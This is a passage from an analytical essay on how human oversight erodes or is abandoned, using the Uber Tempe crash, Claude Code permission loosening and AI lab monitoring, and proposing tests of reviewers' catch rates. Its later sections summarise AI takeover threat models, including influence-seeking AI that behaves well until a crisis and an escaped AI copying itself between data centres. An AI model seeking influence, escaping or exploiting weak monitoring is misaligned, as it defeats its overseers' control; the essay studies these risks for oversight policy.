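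Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. It happened on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later occurred. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car travels about a third of a mile in that time. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds.

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's system detected her but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks.

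| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, with Herzberg now where an attentive driver would normally look | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
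| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The car therefore relied mainly on the operator in an emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and prevent the crash.

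Officially, the operator supervised the whole trip, but she watched the road for at most 66% of the time the car was moving. Even that figure probably overstates how well she supervised, because a person can look at a road without noticing what is on it. The length of each glance away from the road also matters. Someone who looks down for half a second at a time may still see most hazards early enough, but a five-second glance can use up all the time available to react.

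### Complacency or misconduct

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. The NTSB cited research that found this effect in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. A more reliable machine can be harder to supervise, as Bainbridge argued about factory operators.

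Operators of Uber's test cars seldom had a reason to intervene. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its test sites. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, a pedestrian vandalised it. The test car struck something in the other two, once after the operator had steered away from an oncoming vehicle.

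However, the operator chose to stream a television show at work, though complacency may explain why she thought it was safe. The NTSB described her 26.5-second look as deliberate distraction, and Uber's policy was to dismiss operators for using a phone while driving. Whether the cause was complacency or deliberate distraction matters less for Uber, which should have expected both problems and had a camera that could detect either.

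The evidence that her attention declined over time is indirect. The NTSB published glance data for this trip only, so nobody can tell whether she watched more carefully on her first trips, or whether her colleagues did better. The documented decline was in the safeguards around her. Uber removed the second operator and did not check the video more often to compensate. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also saw complacency there, writing in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second operator because everything was going so well.

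### What each state could see

| | San Francisco, December 2016 | Tempe, October 2017 to March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What Uber did | Tested without a permit | Used one operator instead of two and seldom checked the video |
| Did this break the state's testing rules? | Yes, according to the DMV | No |
| What an outsider could observe | Cars on the road from a company with no permit | A person in the driver's seat |
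| What would have revealed the problem | The DMV's list of permits | The video, which only Uber had |
| When it ended | Seven days after the public launch | About five months after the change, when a pedestrian died |

California only had to check its own records to see whether Uber had a permit. A regulator could not have found the problem in Tempe without knowing how often operators looked away, which even Uber had not measured. Counting crashes would not have helped, because an operator can ignore the road for months without consequences if the car makes few serious mistakes.

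The comparison is seriously limited because the two states had different rules. When Uber began testing in Arizona, a 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. Developers did not have to apply to the state. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside, but added no safety conditions for cars with an operator. Uber's breach in San Francisco was testing without a permit, so it could not have committed the same breach in Arizona, which required no permit. Part of the difference in outcomes therefore comes from how much each state chose to regulate.

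California might have missed the decline too. The state required test drivers to have special training and to monitor the car actively. Companies had to report crashes and how often a person or the system switched off autonomous mode. None of these reports measured attention, and an operator who isn't watching may take over less often, which makes the car look better in the reports. Uber was testing in San Francisco again by March 2018, and only the crash in Tempe revealed how seldom the company checked its recordings.

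### Who was held responsible

The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame. Besides the operator's failure, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing to the crash. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there. It had found drugs in her blood that could have impaired her judgement.

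Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. This outcome fits Green's warning that institutions can shift blame onto the person who was meant to catch the mistake, although the operator had also broken a clear rule.

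### What Uber and the states changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. Uber resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two.

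Uber improved the car as well as the supervision. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed its own software to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the car with the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

The new camera continuously measured where operators looked during every trip and alerted someone who could act, though gaze is only a substitute for attention. The NTSB said the changes began to address the problem. Uber restarted testing on a slow one-mile loop, where supervising a car was much easier than on the roads in Tempe, so the restart was a weak test of whether the measures would work across a large fleet.

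The law changed less. By November 2019, Arizona had not tightened its rules, and other developers could still test there as Uber had. The NTSB urged the state to make developers submit applications explaining how they would deal with inattentive operators, and to have experts review those applications. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to make developers' voluntary safety reports mandatory and to assess whether each company monitored its operators adequately.

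Pennsylvania published guidance four months after the crash, and state officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced the guidance. A developer testing above 25 mph needed either a second person in the car or extra training for a single operator. Permits were voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had one and used two people.

### Testing with and without a driver in 2026

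California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages, which resemble Utah's staged licence for prescriptions:

1. The company tests with a safety driver in the car.
2. It tests without one.
3. It applies to deploy the cars commercially.

A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each of the first two stages, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Some provisions take effect later than others. Companies that run robotaxis must also meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements, which the new rules don't change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

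Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. If a car completed 50,000 miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence. In the first stage, an attentive safety driver also prevents crashes that the car would have caused alone, so a clean record doesn't show that the car is ready to drive without a safety driver. The safety case therefore has to supply most of the evidence.

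Since 2018, California has offered separate permits for testing with and without a driver, which makes removing the driver a visible step with an application and a date. By January 2019, it had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver and only one for testing without. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds instead of suspending its whole permit.

A safety driver's attention is still harder to observe. The DMV's announcement lists new reporting on system failures, stranded cars, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Hard braking might sometimes reveal a driver who reacts late, but none of these figures directly measures whether the driver is watching the road.

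A person may still be involved remotely in a driverless car's operation. A remote assistant can provide guidance when the car can't determine how to proceed, and a remote driver can steer or brake it. The 2026 rules set training requirements for both roles.

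## Which path is likelier

Uber's self-driving division broke a permit rule in San Francisco and let supervision weaken in Tempe, so one organisation can lose oversight in both ways. Which path is likelier depends on what one wants to predict: what a typical company or government will do, whether at least one will defect, or which path will do more harm. The answers can differ. If 49 of 50 companies let their reviews decay and one abolishes them, erosion is the typical path, but a treaty against defection has still failed.

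### How cheaper machines could weaken people's influence

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors make a detailed case for slow loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
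3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike threatens nobody if software can replace the strikers.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss in one spreads. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying against the rules that protect them.
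6. If enough systems drift the same way, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

The likelihood of slow erosion depends largely on whether institutions serve people because they need them. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and it relies on soldiers and police who can refuse orders. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, so we have little experience of an economy that doesn't need workers. The nearest evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or similar revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. Even those governments need human soldiers and officials, so AI could reduce governments' dependence on people further than oil has.

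Some remedies may only replace one form of the problem with another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the state for money at the same time as it stops needing them.

The argument covers much more than human review of AI decisions. A company could check everything its AI does and still need fewer workers each year. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in a skill once they think machines will take it over, even if the machines can't do it yet. That would leave fewer people competent to review AI decisions. Anthropic's shift away from junior engineers may be an early example.

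*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar spiral. Institutions bypass human judgement because they see it as an expensive bottleneck, and each bypass leaves people less able to judge the next decision. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the ability to recover control within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual countermeasures. These timescales follow from the mechanisms Sahoo assumed, so they are weak evidence about real institutions.

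Kulveit and his co-authors quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. They give no probability of their own. Critch's estimate is a personal judgement, and there is no record of similar cases to check it against.

### Slow and sudden failures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure and a sudden one. The slow failure happens because machine learning is best at goals that people can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, so an AI system meant to improve the figures may end up suppressing complaints. People correct such measures until the systems become too complex to correct without more AI. Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong.

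In the sudden failure, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well at first, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, the disruption spreads to others, and people can't regain control.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system that reaches nearly every part of society and accelerates unchecked. An accumulative one starts with many AI systems that each do limited harm in particular sectors, and the harms add up until society can't absorb another shock. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, an attack on power grids across three continents sets off a general collapse after years of manipulation, cybercrime, surveillance and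 unemployment.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an erosion of control in which society comes to depend on AI as it does on the power grid, and becomes too dependent to switch it off. It also describes two faster ways to lose control: someone could deliberately release a capable AI agent without safeguards, or AI research done entirely by AI could accelerate beyond its developers' control.

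The slow failures in these accounts resemble erosion, but the sudden ones are often not defections. In Christiano's sudden failure and Kasirzadeh's decisive one, AI systems do the damage, possibly under an operator who never meant to give up control. Deliberately unleashing an agent comes closest to defection, while runaway research counts only if a company or state chose to remove its people from the work. We therefore can't infer how many actors will defect from an estimate of how likely a sudden AI catastrophe is.

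### What a typical organisation does

For a typical organisation, slow erosion looks more likely. Nobody has to propose it or take responsibility for it, and each step saves someone time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as an accumulation of local, often rational decisions to delegate. In a small example, most Claude Code users loosened the permission prompts one exception at a time.

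The probable order of events also makes erosion more likely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly against autonomous agents. If so, many organisations will still have human reviewers for a while, long enough for them to grow tired or lose their skills.

At both Centrelink and Cigna, a central office could estimate how much it would save by cutting reviews and had the power to cut them. These cases suggest that an organisation will remove review in one step, rather than gradually, under those conditions. When review consists of the habits of thousands of programmers, there is usually no estimate of the savings and no single office that could make the cut.

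This difference may shrink because AI agents keep detailed logs. Anthropic could calculate how long its agents waited for employees and how often users approved their actions, and it used such data to justify changing Claude Code's default. As more managers see how much review slows work and how few problems it catches, more of them may end it.

### One defector among fifty

An actor can work much faster by removing a slow reviewer. At Anthropic, agents' sessions could run up to five times as fast if they never waited for people, and the temptation to remove those waits grows as agents improve.

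The real gain from switching to autonomy may be much smaller than an actor expects. A purchasing agent that decides in seconds still has to wait for deliveries, and its mistakes can cost more than the saved time is worth. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, was supposed to save the government money but cost it more than A$2.4 billion. But actors decide based on the gain they expect. Among many actors, one that badly overestimates the gain is especially likely to switch, even if most of the others correctly judge that it isn't worth it.

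Rivalry can also make an actor accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

Even if each actor is unlikely to defect, one of them probably will if there are enough of them. Suppose there are 50 actors, and each has a 2% chance of defecting in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them defects is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

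chance of at least one defection = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Over ten years, at least one defection is almost certain. To keep the ten-year chance below 10%, each actor's yearly chance of defecting would have to be at most about one in 4,700.

The 2% is invented, and there is no better figure in the known cases. The closest is from San Francisco in 2016, when Uber started testing self-driving cars without a permit while 20 other companies had one. One company in 21 is nearly 5%, but this case is well known because a company broke the rule, and groups in which everyone complied get less attention.

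The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a powerful new model or an international crisis would tempt many actors at once. Suppose each actor has a 0.5% chance of defecting in four years out of five and an 8% chance in the fifth, when a powerful new model appears. The average is still 2%. At least one actor defects in about 22% of the years without a new model and 98% of the years with one, so the yearly chance of any defection averages 37%, instead of the 64% under independence. But a year with a new model would bring four defections on average. Shared temptations make years with a defection rarer but increase the number of defections in those years.

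At the extreme, all 50 actors would make the same choice, and the yearly chance of any defection would be only 2%. Something like this could happen if they all took advice from the same AI model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. Decisions could become correlated in the same way.

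If actors imitate a defector, becoming likelier to defect only after one has done so, more defections follow the first, but the chance of a first defection stays at 64%. Fear of punishment could lower that chance. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state making an open bid for AI dominance must already expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Fear of sabotage would not deter a welfare agency or an insurer, because neither threatens a rival state.

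Correlation may help less over a long period than it seems to. If one year in five is tempting and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one defection in ten years is still about 99%. The size of each defection matters more. Uber's launch in San Francisco lasted a week and didn't give the company a lasting lead. If only one defection in 20 gave an actor a lead that others couldn't reverse, the chance of such a defection would be about 5% a year, compared with the original 64% for any defection, and 39% over ten years. In a world with many actors, a defection is therefore very likely, but a decisive one is much less certain.

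### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual loss leave out resistance. He finds only feedback that makes matters worse in Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, such as profits paying for lobbying that produces more profits. Real societies also have feedback that slows a process down. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI.

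Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because their laws, welfare systems and political traditions differ. That would make a worldwide loss of control less likely. Resistance could begin before the technology it opposes exists. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause by acting on their expectations of advanced AI. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees somewhat resembles this, since its signers were responding to an acceleration they expected.

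His criticism is partly unfair, because the accounts of slow loss do discuss resistance. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers revolt and argues that a state with AI-run surveillance and police could stop it early, without needing officers who might refuse orders. Christiano expects populist demands for reform, but thinks they will be poorly directed and that states that slow down sharply will fall behind. The two sides disagree mainly about whether resistance would work. Neither has much evidence about a society as automated as the one they imagine, but there is a record of how people have reacted so far to losing human review.

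| Where review weakened or ended | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in San Francisco | The state's vehicle regulator | Uber stopped within a week of the launch |
| Robodebt | Recipients, journalists, tribunal members and legal aid lawyers | The government stopped about three years after the full launch |
| Cigna's batch denials | Patients, journalists and legislators, once the practice became public after more than ten years | Several states passed laws, and a lawsuit continues |
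| Utah's prescription pilot | The state's medical board, about three months after the launch | The pilot continued on tighter terms |
| Claude Code | A few developers, while most users loosened the prompts themselves | Automatic approval became the default |
| Uber in Tempe | The public had no way of knowing | A pedestrian died before the state acted |

People resisted when they had lost something specific, such as money or medical cover, or when someone had ignored their authority. They also needed somewhere to complain. When reviewers merely stopped paying attention, the people closest to the problem had little reason to object, because a programmer who approves commands without reading them keeps the job and finishes work earlier.

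Jedlička's historical examples fit this pattern, because the Luddites and the screenwriters were defending their livelihoods. Rubber-stamping doesn't take anyone's job, so these examples are better evidence that people will resist the open replacement of workers than that they will resist a slow decline in review. A drop in entry-level hiring may not provoke much organised resistance either, because people can't strike at a company that never hired them.

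Jedlička's objection is stronger against the later steps of Kulveit's argument, in which many people lose income and political influence, but human review may already have lost most of its effect by then. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that an AI system could attempt a takeover whatever the public does.

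### How erosion makes a switch cheaper

An organisation loses little by removing reviewers who have stopped catching errors. The following calculation illustrates this with figures from the coding agents. It combines different groups of people, so it doesn't measure what happened to any one group.

Suppose a team at first lets 20% of an agent's actions through automatically, and its reviewers stop 17% of the dangerous ones they see. Later, the team lets 40% through automatically, and the reviewers stop only 5% of the dangerous ones they see.

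effective review at first = 80% × 17% = 13.6%

effective review later = 60% × 5% = 3%

The 20% and 40% are the shares of sessions, not of single actions, that new and experienced Claude Code users ran entirely on automatic approval. The 17% and 5% come from paid testers near the beginning and end of a session. The first result equals the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% by coincidence.

If the agent proposed 1,000 dangerous actions, ending human review at the start would let 136 more of them through, but ending it later would let only 30 more through. Most of this difference comes from reviewers' inattention. If they had kept catching 17% of the dangerous actions they reviewed, the rise in automatic approval alone would have reduced the number they stopped from 136 to 102.

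On the same numbers, switching to autonomy can become worthwhile even though neither the agent nor the danger has changed. Suppose the agent proposes 100 dangerous actions a year, each of which would cost the company $1,000, and waiting for reviewers costs $10,000 a year. At first, review prevents $13,600 of damage and is worth keeping. Once reviewers have become careless, it prevents only $3,000, and a manager who compares the figures will end it. The cost of waiting may hardly fall in the meantime, because the agent often has to wait for a reviewer to return to their desk, however briefly they then look at the screen.

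A year's figures don't include the value of being able to restore review. A company with inattentive reviewers can train them, give them breaks or show them fewer cases, but once it has cut their jobs, it has to find new people. Centrelink could return to its old method because its officers still remembered how to obtain payroll records. A manager may also have better options than bad review or no review. Anthropic replaced review by inattentive users with a far more effective classifier, so its switch probably prevented more damage than it caused, even though people gave up some direct control.

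Christiano and Kasirzadeh describe a similar connection on a much larger scale, in which slow losses leave society so dependent on AI that an outside shock can cause a rapid and final loss of control. Christiano says in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that people who have delegated enough work to AI may be unable to take it back. By then, AI systems would be doing almost everything, and they might not want people to reverse the change.

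One company's switch to autonomy can also lead to slow erosion at its rivals. When a company ends review and starts working faster, its rivals can respond without openly copying the decision, by keeping every reviewer but doubling the number of cases each one handles.

### Which path would do more harm

The harm from each path depends largely on who is left to respond. If one actor out of 50 switches to autonomy, the other 49 still have working oversight and can investigate that actor, refuse to trade with it or sabotage its systems. If review decays everywhere, nobody may have enough practice to recognise the problem or take over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that humanity has historically been resilient because its many parts failed in different ways. Erosion removes some of that protection if tired reviewers everywhere approve the output of the same few models.

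The damage could also become permanent without looking like a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment among the worst outcomes, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and point out that it could coexist with material prosperity. They don't consider delegating decisions, even on a large scale, to be permanent disempowerment while people can still replace the systems and change the arrangement.

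For AI of limited power, widespread erosion is the worse outcome. A defector such as Centrelink can badly hurt the people who depend on it, but courts and voters can still stop it.

That comparison changes if one unsupervised AI system can overpower everyone else before they react. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single loss of control would be enough, and describe an escaped AI that copies itself between data centres and steals money to fund its plans. The 49 careful actors would have no time to use their oversight, so a single defection could do as much harm as erosion everywhere. How the two paths compare therefore depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of the defences against it.

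### The cases nobody has found

Counting the known cases can't settle which path is more common, because the count includes only cases that became public. Uber announced its launch in San Francisco, but Cigna's covert removal of review became known only through internal records and former employees. Other organisations may have done the same without anyone telling a journalist.

Unnoticed erosion is probably missing from the record as well. The decline in Tempe became public because someone died, and the one in Claude Code because Anthropic published the results of an experiment. AI companies may be overlooking gradual erosion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and notes that the leading companies typically assess their models' capabilities for the sudden kind.

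The same ten known cases can fit opposite conclusions about which path is more common, depending on how often investigators detect each one. Suppose they know of five defections and five cases of erosion. If they find half of all defections but only one in 20 cases of erosion, there are actually 10 defections and 100 cases of erosion. If defectors hide better and the detection rates are reversed, there are 100 defections and 10 cases of erosion.

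The record also makes ending review look more harmful than it is. An office that stops checking an accurate program may never have an accident or a lawsuit, so nobody writes a report about it.

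## Which restrictions catch which path

The table compares event-triggered restrictions, which apply when an actor takes a defined step, with continuing measurement, which requires action when a quantity such as the catch rate crosses a limit. The last two measures in the table apply to what an agent does and can limit the damage however people lost oversight.

| Restriction | What sets it off | Path it catches | Evidence needed | How an actor can comply on paper only |
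|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | AI decides without a person | Defection | Records of who made each decision | Keep a reviewer who signs everything |
| Licence | A plan to remove or reduce review | Defection | Test results before the change | Call the AI's decisions "recommendations" |
| Notice | A planned change in who decides | Defection | The notice, and staff free to contradict it | Describe the change as minor |
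| Waiting period | A defined step, such as finishing a stronger model | Defection, and sudden growth in delegation | The date of the step | Take several smaller steps |
| Planted-error test | Catch rate below a limit | Erosion, and reviewers who only sign | Results from an outside tester | Plant easy errors or warn the reviewers |
| Caseload limit | Too many cases per reviewer | Erosion through overwork | Work logs | Bundle many decisions into one case |
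| Published share of unreviewed decisions | A reporting date | Falling coverage, fast or slow | Complete decision logs | Count a click as a review |
| Expiring delegation | The expiry date | Both, if renewal needs new evidence | Recent test results | Renew automatically |
| Action that no setting can approve | An agent attempts a listed action | Both, for listed actions only | Logs of those actions | Approve without reading |
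| Check by a second machine | Every action | Neither, though it limits the harm from both | The second machine's catch rate | Set it to allow nearly everything |

### Rules that wait for an event

Bans, licences, notice requirements and waiting periods suit defection because a defector acts on a particular date, so the regulator doesn't have to judge whether people are paying attention. California stopped Uber's test cars within a week of their public launch because it only had to check whether they had a permit. Such rules can also apply before any harm occurs, which matters most for mistakes that can't be undone.

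A ban is the simplest of these rules, but it forbids even changes that make people safer. It would have stopped Anthropic from replacing inattentive programmers with a classifier that blocks more than six times as many dangerous commands. A licence allows such a change and lets the regulator demand proof first, as Utah partly does with its stages for prescriptions. A notice requirement stops nothing by itself, but it gives others time to object. It also means that an actor hiding a change has to make a false statement, which investigators can later trace to someone. A waiting period, such as the one in Amodei's pacing plan, gives an organisation time to find out whether its reviewers can cope.

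The easiest way around all four restrictions is to keep a person who approves everything the system produces. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example from recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. A hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score, so only the first application has been reviewed.

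The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. An employer that doesn't realise its system is making decisions alone won't apply for a licence or send a notice. The ICO's draft guidance lists criteria for meaningful review. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and having designed the system doesn't count as involvement. These criteria help, but even a trained reviewer can stop reading the cases they are supposed to review.

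An actor can also avoid a restriction by making changes too small to trigger it. Suppose a company must apply for a licence before any single change that cuts review coverage by ten percentage points or more. Starting from 100%, it can cut nine points every quarter and reach 1% after 11 cuts, in less than three years, without applying. A regulator can close this gap by comparing coverage with a fixed starting point, so that the second cut brings the total to 18 points and triggers the rule. But somebody then has to report coverage every quarter, which makes the rule partly a continuing measurement. The rule would still miss a company that kept coverage at 100% while its reviewers stopped catching errors.

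Numerical limits can make a breach visible early, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to stockpile no more than 300 kg of it, and international inspectors measured both. These limits and a cap on centrifuges left a margin of about a year, the time Iran would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb. The United States left the deal in May 2018. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another, beginning with the stockpile, and the inspectors reported each step. The limits did not by themselves stop Iran, which began enriching to 60% in 2021. A rule on oversight could have a similar margin, for example by requiring action when reviewers' catch rate falls to 70% if they become dangerously unreliable at 50%. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*,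 caution that arms control relies on physical measurements that outside experts can check, and that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. Inspectors can more easily verify whether a reviewer stopped a planted error, provided they control the test.

### Caseloads, published figures and expiry dates

Limits on cases per reviewer address one cause of erosion, high workload. A 2018 newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport baggage screeners whose detection began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. Detection fell by only about 2% at first, but the decline sped up as the shift went on. A regulator could base the limit on how long a careful review takes. If a prescription renewal needs ten minutes and a doctor can concentrate on reviews for four hours a day, the limit is 24 renewals a day.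 The rule has to define a case by the number of decisions in it, because an employer could otherwise get around the limit by putting 50 decisions into one file.

Sudden surges are harder to limit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety company Apollo Research, describes how AI companies rely on automated monitors to filter what people see. Each week, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and people read about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency.

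Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Publishing only the first two delays would make a company in that position look better prepared than it was. If the delays lengthen during a surge, a government can tell that human review is overloaded before anyone works out what the agents did.

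If companies published the share of AI decisions that no human reviews, outsiders could see review coverage fall, whether it fell in a day or over several years. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity at the leading companies reaches human safety reviewers. For Anthropic, they had to work backwards from the number of flags, because the company doesn't report how many transcripts its agents produce. If companies all defined the share in the same way, outsiders could compare them and follow the trend.

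Deciding what share is too high would be harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A single legal minimum would require too much review of one system or too little of the other.

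An expiring delegation lets AI decide a class of cases without review until a set date, after which people review those cases again unless someone renews the permission. This works against erosion, which normally continues as long as nobody acts. Claude Code's "don't ask again" rules for shell commands have no expiry date, so an exception a programmer makes in a hurry can last for the rest of the project. If each rule lapsed after 30 days, programmers would have to decide again, although some would avoid the question by writing broader rules.

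The EDPS discusses a related proposal to limit or rotate the terms of overseers, so that overseers don't grow too close to the organisation they watch. People may start renewing the AI's authority without reading what they sign. To prevent this, a regulator could require two things before each renewal: a recent planted-error test and a week in which staff handle the cases without AI. If nobody can still do the work, the organisation learns that it could not take the decisions back from the AI.

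### How many planted errors a test needs

Even a good reviewer will sometimes miss several planted errors by bad luck, so the tester needs enough of them to tell luck from decline, and has to withdraw any that get through before they take effect. The standard approximation for this number, *n*, is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is the healthy catch rate and *p*₁ the lower rate that the tester wants to detect. The figure 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the test wrongly flags one healthy reviewer in 20. The figure 0.842 sets the test's power at 80%, which means that it flags four in five reviewers whose catch rate really has fallen to *p*₁. For a healthy rate of 80%, the two cases work out as follows:

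fall to 50%: (0.658 + 0.421) ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.60, and 3.60² ≈ 13

fall to 70%: (0.658 + 0.386) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 10.44, and 10.44² ≈ 109

| Catch rate falls from 80% to | Planted errors needed | Time needed at two a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 60% | 29 | About 3 months |
| 70% | 109 | About a year |
| 75% | 418 | About 4 years |

The approximation is slightly low for small samples, and an exact calculation gives 17 errors instead of 13. Halving the fall still roughly quadruples the number of errors needed. A collapse therefore shows up within weeks, while a slow decline takes about eight times as many errors to detect, even after the catch rate has dropped ten points. In practice, a slow decline is even harder to detect because the rate keeps changing during the test. A reviewer who declines steadily from 80% to 70% over a year averages about 75%, and a test with 109 errors spread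 over that year would miss the decline more often than not.

Pooling results from a team makes the test faster. If 20 reviewers each see six planted errors, the tester has 120 results and can detect a fall in the team's average to 70%. But that average could mean everyone has slipped a little, or that 17 reviewers are still at 80% and the other three catch only about 13%. To judge one person, the tester has to collect results over a longer period. Hofer and Schwaninger reached a similar view about airport screeners in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), and strongly advised combining data until the sample is large enough.

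With 20 healthy reviewers, each round of individual tests will falsely flag one on average, so a first flag is a good reason for a break and a second test, but not for dismissal. The tester must also count the good proposals that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every bad one.

The hardest part of testing reviewers with planted errors is choosing the errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems make "alien" mistakes, unlike those people make at the same task, and that reviewers may find them harder to spot. Reviewers could therefore catch most planted human errors and still miss the AI's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence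 that could expose a particular fault. Such reviewers would pass a test in which generic checks reveal every planted error.

### Minimum review times and rejection targets

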